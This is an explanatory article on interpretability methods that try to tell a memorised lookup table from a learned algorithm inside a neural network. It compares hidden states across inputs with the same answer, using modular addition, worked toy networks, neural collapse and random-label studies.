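# Telling a learned lookup table from a learned algorithm by comparing internal states across inputs with the same output

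## What separates a lookup table from an algorithm in a neural network?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through long chains of simple arithmetic. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights, or parameters. A training procedure sets these weights by giving the network examples with known answers, measuring the error, and changing every weight slightly to reduce it, many thousands of times. When the trained network gives right answers, its makers often cannot say how. It may have stored the answers to its training examples one by one, as in a lookup table, or it may have learned an algorithm, a general procedure that works out each answer afresh. One proposed way to find out is to give the network different inputs that share a correct answer and check whether its internal activity matches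 across them.

### Layers, hidden states and a running example

Most networks compute in layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by its weights and applies a simple non-linear step to the sums, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The resulting numbers are called activations, and all of a layer's activations for one input make up its hidden state. The last layer produces logits, one score for each possible answer, and the network's answer is the one with the highest score.

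A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time, applying the same weights at every step. Each item updates a single list of numbers, the hidden state, which holds everything the network retains from earlier items. A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, keeps a separate list for every position in the text. Its attention layers move information between positions, and its other layers process each position separately.

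Much of the research on this question uses modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by some number p. On a clock face, p is 12, so a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1. The task is useful because one can list every possible input and there is still a rule worth learning. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks with p = 59. This gives 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs of numbers from 0 to 58, and each of the 59 answers belongs to exactly 59 pairs. For instance, 40 + 30, 41 + 29 and 5 + 6 all give 11. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used p = 113, which makes 12,769 pairs. They gave a one-layer transformer the two numbers followed by an equals sign, and read the logits at the position of the equals sign.

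### Tables, algorithms and the cases in between

A lookup table stores a separate entry for each input and returns the output stored there. An algorithm uses a fixed procedure to compute the output from parts of the input, and has no separate entry for each whole input. For addition modulo 59, the table has 3,481 rows, one of which pairs (40, 30) with 11. The algorithm adds 40 and 30, then subtracts 59 because the sum is at least 59.

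In the online post *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, Alfred Harwood (2025) offers a criterion for calling something a lookup table, which is that for every input, one can point to a row that belongs to that particular input. A table whose entries have been compressed into short codes is still a table, because each code stands for one input or one output.

Many programs fall between a lookup table and an algorithm, as a commenter on the post pointed out. One of the commenter's examples was a program for the function that reduces x modulo 10 and squares the remainder. The program computes the remainder, then looks up its square in a ten-row table. Harwood accepts that there is a spectrum but counts this program as computing the function, because infinitely many inputs share each row and the reduction step captures something true about the function. The other example was a program that can check an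 answer but can't find one directly, so it tries every candidate until one passes. This is very inefficient, but unless the checking step contains a table, the program has no rows and is an algorithm by the definition above.

Neural networks routinely mix lookup tables and algorithms. The networks of Zhong and colleagues first replace each number with its embedding, a learned list of numbers. The embeddings form a lookup table with 59 rows, but each row represents only one number of the input pair, so the network must still combine two rows. To add by lookup table, the network would need a separate arrangement of weights for every pair, including one used only for (40, 30).

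A chain of small tables is harder to classify. In *Learning and Memorization*, Chatterjee (2018) built a network of lookup tables to test how much a system can learn if it can only memorise. The network had to separate images of the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from images of 5 to 9, with each of the 784 pixels reduced to black or white. A single table over whole images would need 2<sup>784</sup> rows, nearly all empty, since there are only 60,000 training images. Chatterjee instead used five layers of 1,024 small tables, which fed one final table. Each table was connected to a few randomly chosen tables in the previous layer or, in the first layer, to a few pixels. Each row records the answer that most often went with that pattern of bits in training.

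With 12 inputs per table, this chain of tables classified 99% of the training images and 90% of new ones correctly, where guessing gets 50%. When the answers were shuffled, leaving no pattern to find, it reached 82% on the training images and chance on new ones. With 16 inputs per table, which gives each table 65,536 rows, training accuracy rose to 100% and accuracy on new images fell to 66%. Although every component is a lookup table, the chain as a whole is not, because no row belongs to a whole image. Yet it would be odd to say that the chain contains a rule for telling a 3 from an 8. The definitions divide a spectrum in two, so some real systems will be hard to classify.

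### Why right answers do not settle the question

A lookup table can return exactly what an algorithm returns on any finite set of inputs. Someone who sees only the inputs and outputs therefore cannot tell which one a network uses, no matter how many of the outputs are correct.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block takes this point to an extreme. English has finitely many words, so there are finitely many conversations that people could type in an hour. Suppose a very large team lists all those in which one party's contributions are sensible, and a machine stores the list. Each time the interrogator types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and prints the next line. It would respond sensibly for the full hour, whatever anyone asked, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that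 whether behaviour is intelligent depends in part on how a system produces it. Nobody could compile such a list in practice, but the argument only needs the list to be possible in principle.

This problem arises in practice with large language models. Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) point out in *SoK*, their survey of memorisation, that a correct answer to a factual question does not show whether the model had stored the answer, reasoned its way to it, or made up something that happened to be true. For example, if the training documents state that A is a student of B and that B is a professor at university X, a model may correctly answer where A studies even though no document states this.

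The usual remedy is to keep some inputs out of training and test the network on those. A table of the training pairs has no row for a held-out pair, so its answer can only be right by chance, which for p = 113 happens less than 1% of the time. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on 30% of their 12,769 pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the held-out pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its held-out accuracy climbed to nearly 100%, a delayed jump called grokking. In a clean experiment, high held-out accuracy is therefore strong evidence against a plain table of the training pairs.

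Testing on held-out inputs is weaker evidence in other cases, because those inputs may not really be new. Addition gives the same result in either order, so a table that ignored the order of its two inputs would answer about 30% of the held-out pairs in that experiment, because the training set contained those pairs in reverse order. The training text of a language model is too large to curate carefully, so a tester can seldom be certain that it lacked a given question or a close paraphrase. Small domains may also leave the tester with little or nothing to hold out. There are only 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, and a large collection of text may include nearly all of their sums. Chatterjee's tables scored 90% on new images, so even a good score on new inputs does not prove that no memorising took place.

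A network may also combine a lookup table with an algorithm. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular arithmetic with some of the training answers replaced by random ones. In one setting, they trained on half of all input pairs and corrupted 35% of the training answers. No rule yields the corrupted answers, so a network can reproduce them only by storing them. Without regularisation (techniques, such as a penalty on large weights, that discourage a network from fitting every detail of its data), the network stored them and still scored close to 100% on held-out pairs.

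Different neurons, the individual units of the hidden layer, stored the corrupted answers and computed the correct ones. Some neurons had weights that rose and fell in a regular wave as the input number increased, and others had no such pattern. When Doshi and colleagues deleted the least wave-like neurons first, the network lost the corrupted answers and kept its held-out accuracy. When they deleted the most wave-like neurons first, it lost its held-out accuracy and kept the corrupted answers. A network can therefore contain both a lookup table and an algorithm, and a perfect held-out score doesn't reveal the table. The experimenters found it here only because they had planted wrong answers in the training data. If all the training answers had been correct, storing some of them would not have changed the network's outputs.

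A low score on held-out pairs can also mislead, because the network may already contain a partly formed algorithm. Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm in their finished network, which treats numbers as positions on circles, and then measured how far earlier snapshots of the same network relied on it. They deleted either the algorithm's contribution to the logits or everything else, and checked how the error changed. The algorithm formed gradually between about pass 1,400 and pass 9,400, while the error on held-out pairs stayed flat. Performance on those pairs jumped only afterwards, as the penalty on large weights removed the stored answers.

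### The argument from size

We can learn more from a program's behaviour if we also know its length. A program that computes x + 1 has the same length whether we test it on ten inputs or ten million, whereas a lookup table needs a new entry for every input it must get right. Harwood quantifies this difference.

Let the table hold M entries, counting inputs and outputs together, and let entry i occur n<sub>i</sub> times (an output recurs whenever several inputs share it). Give each distinct entry a codeword of l<sub>i</sub> bits. The length of the table is then

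$$L = \sum_i n_i\, l_i .$$

The program must be able to tell where one codeword stops and the next starts. Codes that allow this obey the Kraft–McMillan inequality,

$$\sum_i 2^{-l_i} \le 1 ,$$

which works like a budget. A one-bit codeword uses up half of it and a two-bit codeword a quarter, so a few short codewords force the others to be long. The shortest table spends the whole budget and gives the short codewords to the entries that occur most often. Minimising L under this constraint makes 2<sup>−l<sub>i</sub></sup> proportional to n<sub>i</sub>. Since the first quantities add up to 1 and the second to M, each codeword has length log<sub>2</sub>(M/n<sub>i</sub>), and the table as a whole needs at least

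$$L_{\min} = \sum_i n_i \log_2 \frac{M}{n_i}$$

bits. The full program is longer still, because it also contains the routines for searching and decoding. If a black box answers every tested input correctly and its program is shorter than L<sub>min</sub>, the program is not a table of this kind.

If a table maps 1,000 distinct inputs to 1,000 distinct outputs, and no string is both an input and an output, then M is 2,000, every n<sub>i</sub> is 1, and the table needs 2,000 × log<sub>2</sub> 2,000, or about 21,900 bits (less than three kilobytes). Harwood's example is a program one million bits long that seems to append a thousand zeros to whatever it receives. About 31,500 correct answers are enough to rule out a table. Repeated outputs get short codewords, so a tester can rule out a table faster by choosing inputs whose outputs differ. This test shows only that the program is not a table.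 The program might still compute some other function that agrees with the intended one on every input tried so far.

Another objection under the post was that the distinction matters little. The commenter argued that for almost any prediction about a black box, *which* algorithm it runs is more important than whether it contains a table, and that nearly all real programs are mixtures anyway. Harwood answered with an example of two AI systems that perform equally well in their training environment, one by computing the best action and the other by looking it up. If there are more possible inputs than rows in the table, the two systems will behave differently on some input, and someone who knows the mechanisms can expect this in advance. He concedes that there is little left to distinguish when the table covers every possible input. Both sides seem to be right. Asking which algorithm a network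 uses makes sense only if it uses one, but a verdict of "no table" would lump different algorithms together, such as those that the networks of Zhong and colleagues learned for the same sums after small changes in design.

The size argument is hard to apply to networks because they have many weights and, in experiments like these, few inputs. For all 3,481 sums modulo 59, Harwood's formula gives about 68,400 bits, roughly two thirds of them for storing the inputs. But if the outputs are stored in a fixed order (0 + 0, 0 + 1, 0 + 2 and so on), each output's position identifies its input, and the table needs only 3,481 × log<sub>2</sub> 59, or about 20,500 bits. A network could hold that in 640 parameters of 32 bits each. This is still a lookup table by any ordinary standard, but it is far smaller than Harwood's bound allows, because the bound covers only tables that store the inputs as entries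 and search through them.

Real networks have far more room than that. The dimensions that Nanda and colleagues report work out at about 227,000 parameters, while a fixed-order table of all 12,769 sums modulo 113 takes about 87,000 bits. Even if each parameter could hold only a single usable bit, the table would fit more than twice over. (How many bits the trained weights really carry is a separate measurement, and a harder one.)

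The size argument rules out a table of all sentences in a large language model because, as Harwood notes, possible sentences outnumber the parameters. But the model could still store a table of the few thousand sums that somebody happens to test. It could also use a table at one stage of a longer computation. A commenter suggested, and Harwood agreed, that the relevant limit in that case is the number of distinct outputs. Addition modulo 59 has only 59 outputs, which take a few hundred bits to store, and every network that anyone studies is large enough to hold them. Since neither outputs nor parameter counts can settle the question, the remaining evidence is in the hidden states the network produces for 40 + 30, 41 + 29 and 5 + 6, which all equal 11 modulo 59.

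## How are internal states compared across inputs with the same answer?

The experimenter first sorts the inputs by their correct answers. For addition modulo 59, this gives 59 groups of 59 pairs of numbers. The experimenter then runs the trained network on every pair, records the hidden state at every layer, and measures the distance between every two states in the same layer. In each layer, about 101,000 of these distances are between pairs with the same answer, and nearly six million are between pairs with different answers. If a layer has reduced each pair to its sum, the same-answer distances in that layer should be close to zero.

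The experimenter must also choose where to read the state. In a recurrent network, this has to be after the network has processed the whole input. In a transformer that processes text from left to right, the state at the first number cannot depend on the second, so only later positions, such as the equals sign, can hold the sum.

### A ratio of distances

Raw distances mean little by themselves, because activations in one layer may be ten times larger than in another. Dividing one average distance by another removes this difference in scale:

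$$R=\frac{\text{mean of } \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert \text{ over pairs of inputs with the same answer}}{\text{mean of } \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert \text{ over pairs of inputs with different answers}}$$

h(x) is the hidden state for input x at the chosen layer, and the double bars denote Euclidean distance. R is 0 if all same-answer states are identical, 1 if sharing an answer makes no difference to the average distance, and greater than 1 if same-answer states are farther apart on average than other states.

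Researchers often use variances instead, which are quicker to compute. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, give a standard version from research on neural collapse, the tendency of last-layer states with one label to converge to a single point late in training:

$$\mathrm{NC1}=\frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i\in S_c}\lVert h_i-\mu_c\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c}\lVert \mu_c-\mu_G\rVert^2}$$

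There are N inputs and K answers. S<sub>c</sub> is the set of inputs with answer c, μ<sub>c</sub> is their mean state, and μ<sub>G</sub> is the mean of all states. The top line measures how widely states scatter around their group's mean, and the bottom line measures how widely the group means scatter.

### Four networks that add small numbers

A task small enough to work by hand shows what R can and cannot reveal. Suppose a and b can each be 0, 1 or 2, and the network outputs their ordinary sum. There are nine possible inputs and five possible answers. Comparing every input with every other gives five comparisons between inputs with the same answer and 31 between inputs with different answers.

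Network A is a lookup table. It has nine hidden units, one per pair, and each unit is 1 for its own pair and 0 for the others. Any two states differ by 1 in exactly two units, so they are √2 (about 1.41) apart.

Network B has a single hidden unit that holds a + b, so its state is 2 for the inputs (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0).

Network C starts with the nine units of network A and adds a second hidden layer with one unit per answer. The units for (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0) all switch on the same unit in that layer, so these three inputs also have the same state there. The network is still a lookup table, because each pair has its own unit in the first layer.

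Network D has two hidden units, one holding a and the other holding b. It gives each possible answer c the score

$$2c(a+b)-c^2=(a+b)^2-\bigl(c-(a+b)\bigr)^2 ,$$

which is highest when c equals a + b. For (0, 2), the answers 0 to 4 score 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0, so the network answers 2. No part of it belongs to a whole pair, so it is an algorithm. Yet its states for (0, 2) and (2, 0) are √8, or 2.83, apart, while its states for (0, 2) and (1, 2), which have different answers, are only 1 apart.

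| Network and layer | Mechanism | Distance from (0, 2) to (2, 0), same answer | Distance from (0, 2) to (1, 2), different answers | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, hidden layer | Table | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| B, hidden layer | Algorithm | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| C, second hidden layer | Table | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
| D, hidden layer | Algorithm | 2.83 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

If we treated a low R as the sign of an algorithm, we would classify networks A and B correctly but misclassify C and D. Measuring R at every layer doesn't help much, because the table and the algorithm have almost the same profile. In network C, R drops from 1 in the first hidden layer to 0 in the second. In network D, it drops from 1.04 in the hidden layer to 0 in the logits, because the logits depend only on a + b.

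D's hidden layer hasn't computed anything yet, since it only copies the input, but R cannot show this. To know that the two units are the inputs to an addition, one has to look at what the next layer does with them.

With the variance version, an experimenter can't assume that NC1 will be 1 when states aren't grouped by answer. Network A doesn't group its states by answer at all, yet its NC1 is 0.8. This is because the sums 0 and 4 have only one pair each, and a group of one has no spread, which pulls the average down.

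### Cosine similarity and similarity matrices

Many studies replace distance with cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two states u and v:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Doubling all the activations doesn't change it, which is useful when their overall size is irrelevant but misleading when the size encodes the answer. In network B, the states for sums of 1 and 4 are both positive numbers, so their cosine similarity is 1, even though the network distinguishes the two sums perfectly.

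A few large activations can also hide differences in the rest. The states (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, but it falls to 0 if the first number is removed. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) documents this problem in transformer language models, where one to five dimensions accounted for the variability in similarity. Removing a single dimension often changed which words counted as similar, even though these dimensions did not drive the models' behaviour. The paper recommends first standardising the states by subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. It found straight-line distance uninformative for the same reason, so R needs this step too.

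Representational similarity analysis compares patterns of distances between internal states. The experimenter fills a matrix with the distance between the states for each pair of inputs, then correlates its entries with those of a second matrix. The second matrix can come from another network, or it can describe a hypothesis, with 0 for each pair of inputs that share an answer and 1 for all other pairs. Because the method uses only distances, it can compare networks with different numbers of units.

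Similarity between inputs distorts the result. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two scrambled copies of an image-recognition network by adding large random noise to its weights. On a related score called centred kernel alignment, the first layers of the two scrambled copies scored 0.99 out of 1, while those of the original network and a version trained further on similar images scored only 0.95. Images that look alike produce similar activations even in a scrambled network, so both matrices mostly reflected the images. Cui and colleagues then used regression to subtract the part of each matrix predicted by input similarity. The scores fell to 0.43 for the scrambled copies and 0.72 for the trained networks, so the trained networks now scored higher, as one would expect.

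Even without this distortion, what a network computes doesn't determine its matrix. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example with four units that encode a direction on a circle. The units' preferred directions are spaced 90 degrees apart. Each unit's activation is the cosine of the angle between the input and the unit's preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative.

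If the preferred directions are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, inputs at those four angles each activate one unit. Any two of these states are 1.41 apart, as in network A, although the units encode a continuous angle and store no entries. Rotating all the preferred directions by 45 degrees makes each input activate two units and reduces the distance between neighbouring inputs' states to 1. A suitable linear readout recovers the angle perfectly in both cases. The example matters for modular addition because the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed also represents numbers as positions on circles.

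### What comparing weights can mean

A trained network applies the same weights to every input, so the weights themselves can't be compared across inputs the way activations can. But which weights matter can differ between inputs, and there are several ways to measure this.

The simplest way to compare internal states is to list the units that are active on each input, since a unit at zero passes nothing on. Another way is to compute a gradient for each input, which measures how much the output changes per small change in each weight. Attribution methods divide the output score among the units, for example by multiplying each unit's activation by its outgoing weight.

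In network D, all three are misleading in the same way as the hidden states. The pair (0, 2) activates only the unit for b, and (2, 0) activates only the unit for a. The weight from each unit to the score for answer 2 is 4, so the unit for b contributes 8 for the first pair and the unit for a contributes 8 for the second. For (1, 1), each contributes 4. The gradient for each of these weights equals the activation of the unit that feeds it, so it adds no information. The pairs (0, 2) and (2, 0) therefore rely on separate weights, as they would in a table. Zhong and colleagues avoid part of this problem with a measure they call gradient symmetricity, which compares how an output depends on each of the two input numbers.

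To compare weights between two networks, the experimenter must first find the order of units that makes the networks match best, because the order of units in a layer is arbitrary. Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025), in *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, did this for 100 small networks that had learned to turn x into 2x + 2. A network could double x and then add 2, or add 1 and then double. To tell which, they retrained each network on new functions such as 4x + 2 and 4x + 4. A network that doubles first needs one adjustment to reach 4x + 2 and two to reach 4x + 4, so it should learn 4x + 2 faster than 4x + 4. By this standard, 13 networks doubled first, 54 added first, and 33 fitted neither description consistently.

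Similarity matrices did not separate the two kinds of network, because networks of the same kind were not significantly more alike than networks of different kinds. Matched weights differed, but too little to predict a network's kind. These results are failures only if relearning speed identifies the algorithm, and Morrison and colleagues had no independent check of that. The comparison also involves two algorithms and no lookup table. In an earlier abstract, *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, Morrison (2024) argues that a network that had memorised four outputs would have to adjust each one separately, and so would learn neither new function faster.

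### How much a match is worth

The four hand-built networks suggest treating agreement between states as evidence of varying strength. Let E be an observation, such as "same-answer states coincide in this layer". By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{table}\mid E)}{P(\text{algorithm}\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid \text{table})}{P(E\mid \text{algorithm})}\times\frac{P(\text{table})}{P(\text{algorithm})} .$$

Similarity between same-answer states at a given layer helps distinguish a table from an algorithm only if it is more probable under one than the other. Both kinds of network must send same-answer inputs to the same output, so agreement near the output is expected from either. Suppose that same-answer states nearly coincide just before the output in 95 of 100 networks known to be tables and in 98 of 100 known to be algorithms. Observing this in another network would then reduce the odds that it is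 a table by only about 3%.

Agreement in an early layer can be much stronger evidence, especially when the network has never seen the inputs. An algorithm like network B produces this agreement automatically, whereas a table has no row for unseen inputs. Disagreement in an early layer is weak evidence, because networks A and D both show it. How weak depends on how often training produces networks like D, which only experiments can determine.

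The right layer to compare also depends on the kind of memorising. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examined language models that had memorised some wrong answers, including to addition problems. Its findings suggest that the models first compute intermediate results that would lead to the correct answer, then use them in higher layers to produce the memorised one. The middle layers of such a model could look like an algorithm even though the last layers act as a table.

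### The controls a study needs

An untrained network of the same design shows how much grouping the inputs create by themselves. With images, this grouping may be considerable, since two pictures of a 3 tend to look alike. With addition, inputs with the same answer are farther apart on average than inputs with different answers. Two different pairs with the same sum never share a number in the same position, because if a is the same then b must be too. If each number has its own input unit, pairs that share a number in the same position are 1.41 apart and pairs that don't are 2 apart. R is therefore 1.20 for the nine pairs above before the network processes them. The same calculation gives 1.01 for addition modulo 59, so the effect is serious mainly in very small tasks.

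The comparison should also match pairs for input similarity. In network D, R falls from 1.04 to 0.84 if the different-answer comparisons include only pairs that share no number, but the inputs in these pairs also tend to differ by larger amounts. If each same-answer comparison has a partner in which a and b change by equally large steps, such as (0, 2) to (1, 1) against (0, 1) to (1, 2), then R is exactly 1. The same algorithm thus gives three values of R, one above and one below the table's 1.00, so an experimenter needs to choose a matching rule before seeing the results. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a 2023 survey of such measures, notes that the number of inputs can also change similarity scores.

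A network trained on random labels shows how much memorisation alone can make hidden states group together. The experimenter shuffles the answers, trains a network of the same design until it fits them, and computes R twice, once for groups with the same assigned answer and once for groups with the same true answer. Both values are needed because a network that memorises can still retain real structure. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that classifiers built from the hidden states of networks trained on shuffled labels could often recover the true labels of held-out data. Hidden states that group by the true answer therefore don't rule out memorisation.

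Inputs outside the training set can separate tables from algorithms that look the same on training data. Suppose network C has no row for (2, 0). That pair then activates nothing in either hidden layer, and its second-layer state lies at distance 1 from the state for every answer. Network D still gives (2, 0) the same logits as (1, 1). C would also answer (2, 0) incorrectly, so held-out accuracy alone would distinguish the two networks. Comparing states adds information beyond accuracy when a partly formed algorithm has begun to group new inputs but does not yet produce the right answers for them.

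Training several networks from different starting weights also helps. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) found that networks that had memorised the same random labels agreed on the training examples but differed substantially on new images. If several networks group new inputs in the same way, the grouping is less likely to be an accident of the starting weights.

Even with all these controls, a network whose internal states form tight groups could still retain information about individual inputs. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gave each training image an arbitrary label and attached a small classifier after each layer of an image-recognition transformer to predict that label. The classifier after the first layer got almost none of the labels right, but those after later layers got most of them right. The later layers therefore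 still held enough detail to tell individual images apart, even though one would expect images of the same class to lie closest together there.

### Within-group comparisons in recent studies

Several recent studies look for memorisation in hidden states without grouping inputs by answer. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) examines samples from image generators one at a time and flags a sample as memorised when its activations are "spiky", meaning that a few units are far more active than the rest. *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) rewords a question until the model switches between a memorised answer and a computed one, then compares the two hidden states. Its paired inputs have the same meaning but different outputs, whereas a same-answer comparison uses different inputs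 with the same output.

Two studies from 2025 measure the spread of states within each class, in networks that memorise first and generalise later. Sakamoto and Sato trained a four-layer network on handwritten digits, with starting weights eight times larger than usual to delay generalisation. They tracked the numerator of NC1, rescaled by the length of the longest state. While the network was only memorising, its states separated the training digits by class, but the states of new digits were widely scattered around their class means. By step 100,000, the states of each class of training digits had shrunk almost to a point, those of new digits had tightened around their class means, and accuracy on new digits was 88%. The spread on training digits fell when accuracy on new digits rose, well after the network had fitted the training set.

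They also proved a bound that helps explain the link. Let V be the variance of one class's states, including those of new inputs, and let m be the distance from the class mean to the boundary with another class. If the mean is on the correct side of the boundary, the probability of mistaking the class for the other is at most 1/(1 + m²/V), which is 10% when m is three times the square root of V. The bound therefore guarantees few errors when V is small relative to m², but a large V does not imply many errors.

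Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, got a less encouraging result on modular arithmetic. They trained a two-layer transformer on half of the input pairs and divided the spread within groups by the squared distance between group means. This ratio fell sharply when the network began to generalise, but it had already started to fall while the network was only memorising. The different measures may explain part of the disagreement with Sakamoto and Sato, because fitting the training set pushes the group means apart, which lowers this ratio even if no group becomes tighter. The tasks and network designs also differ, so the two studies don't settle whether the timing on training inputs is a dependable sign.

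In both studies, accuracy on held-out inputs had already shown which phase the network was in. Neither tested whether the spread could identify memorisation in a network of unknown type, and a second experiment by Han and colleagues suggests that treating a wide spread as a sign of memorisation could wrongly flag a network that generalises. They trained an image-recognition network on small photographs in ten classes and rewarded it for keeping same-class states spread out relative to the distances between classes. The ratio of spread to distance rose through most of training, yet accuracy on new photographs was as good as without the reward.

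## Do networks that only memorise look different inside?

A network trained on random labels can fit them only by memorising the label of each training example. Researchers can therefore use it as a known case of memorising and compare it with a network of the same design trained on the true labels.

This comparison became standard after Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) that ordinary image classifiers can fit random labels completely. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. A network with about 1.6 million parameters learned 100% of the random labels but got only 9.78% of new photographs right, about the 10% expected from guessing. With the true labels and the same settings, it again scored 100% on the training photographs but got 85.75%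 of new ones right.

On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, another network learned 95.20% of about a million random labels, using training settings that had not been adjusted for the purpose. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. Networks also fit labels attached to images of pure noise, and began to do so sooner than with random labels on real photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images are easier to tell apart than photographs of the same kind of object.

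A perfect training score is therefore compatible with pure memorising. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out, the experiment implies that these networks are not limited to simple functions, yet they generalise well on natural data. The explanation has to lie in what training does with the network's capacity, so one might hope to see a difference in the hidden states. (A random-label network need not be a plain lookup table, however. Chatterjee's chain of small tables learned most of its shuffled labels without a row for any whole image.)

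### Collapse in the last layer

Training usually continues after a network gets every training example right. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied how the last hidden layer changes in this period. They trained 480 models across three families of network and seven image datasets, and found a pervasive pattern that they named neural collapse.

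The class means also became equally distant from their common centre and as far apart in angle as possible. Three means form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. In general, C means form a regular simplex in C − 1 dimensions, and the cosine between any two, measured from the centre, is −1/(C − 1). The network then in effect chooses the class with the nearest mean.

Papyan and colleagues measure the spread within classes by

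$$\frac{1}{C}\,\operatorname{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_W\,\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\bigr).$$

Σ<sub>W</sub> is the covariance matrix of the states around their own class means, and Σ<sub>B</sub> is the covariance matrix of the class means around the overall mean. The dagger denotes a pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix only in the directions where it is not zero, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This version divides within-class spread by between-class spread direction by direction, whereas Sakamoto and Sato's version divides the totals.

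The ratio of totals and Papyan and colleagues' measure can differ greatly. Suppose three class means vary by 1 along one axis and by 0.01 along a second, and the states in each class vary by 0.01 along both. The ratio of totals is 0.02/1.01, or about 0.02, which looks like near-perfect collapse. Papyan and colleagues' measure is (0.01 + 1)/3, or about 0.34, because the classes overlap along the second axis. But scatter along a third axis, where the class means don't differ, adds nothing to their measure, so a layer can score zero on it and still hold information about individual inputs.

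As the classes collapsed, accuracy on new images rose in 18 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset, usually by less than one percentage point. Papyan and colleagues counted better generalisation among the benefits of collapse. If collapse reliably came with better generalisation, it might help identify a network that had learned something general.

Networks that only memorise can also show neural collapse, in which inputs with the same label end up with nearly the same last-layer state. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and trained networks of two designs at several widths. Networks that were wide enough learned all the labels, and their last-layer states collapsed. Wider networks had lower training error and stronger collapse. Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022),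 in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, note that Mixon and colleagues had already reported collapse under random labels in 2020.

A simplified model explains why. If the earlier layers are flexible enough to put each image's state anywhere, we can treat the states h<sub>i</sub> as free variables and ask which arrangement minimises the training objective:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\mathcal{L}(Wh_i+b,\;y_i)+\frac{\lambda_W}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda_H}{2}\sum_i\lVert h_i\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda_b}{2}\lVert b\rVert^2$$

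Here W and b are the weights of the last layer, y<sub>i</sub> is the label of image i, 𝓛 is the error on that image, and the λ terms penalise large values. Replacing every state in a class with the class mean cannot raise the average error, because the error is a convex function of the state. It also lowers the penalty on the states unless they were already identical. The best arrangement therefore has exactly one point per label. The objective does not include the images themselves, so this holds whether or not their labels are true. Zhu and colleagues proved that the points also form a simplex when every class has the same number of images and there are at least as many units as classes.

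Agreement between same-answer states in the last layer is therefore not evidence of an algorithm. The same was true of the hand-built network C with nine inputs, but one could dismiss that example as contrived, whereas these were ordinary networks trained in the ordinary way.

A lack of collapse is not evidence of memorising either. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked the same measure on two photograph datasets and two text datasets, and found no strong evidence of collapse even after more than three times the usual amount of training. Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*, note that practical networks typically do not reach exact collapse. One reason is that later layers cannot freely rearrange the states they receive from earlier ones, so the simplified model's assumption that they can is only approximately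 true.

Held-out inputs are more useful here than training inputs. Hui and colleagues (2022) report in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* that collapse is reliable across many settings on training data but not on test data. They also report that stronger collapse on training data can go with worse performance on new data. Zhu and colleagues trained the same network with three optimisation methods, and all three produced collapse, but the networks differed notably in test accuracy.

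### The depth at which classes merge

The simplified model covers only the last layer, so earlier layers might still distinguish the two kinds of network. *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (Parker, Onal and Stengel, 2023) examined classifiers trained with true labels and found some degree of collapse in most hidden layers, typically more in deeper ones. Nearly all the reduction in within-class spread happened in the shallower layers, while the angles between class means kept widening with depth.

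Galanti and colleagues compared networks trained on true and random labels. In each layer, they computed the mean state of every class and assigned each training input to the class with the nearest mean. The effective depth is the first layer at which this rule misclassifies no more than a chosen share ε of the inputs. It rose steadily as they replaced more of the training labels with random ones, but stayed roughly the same when they added layers to an already deep network. So the states within each class merge in a later layer when the network has to memorise more, though they merge by the end whether the labels are true or random.

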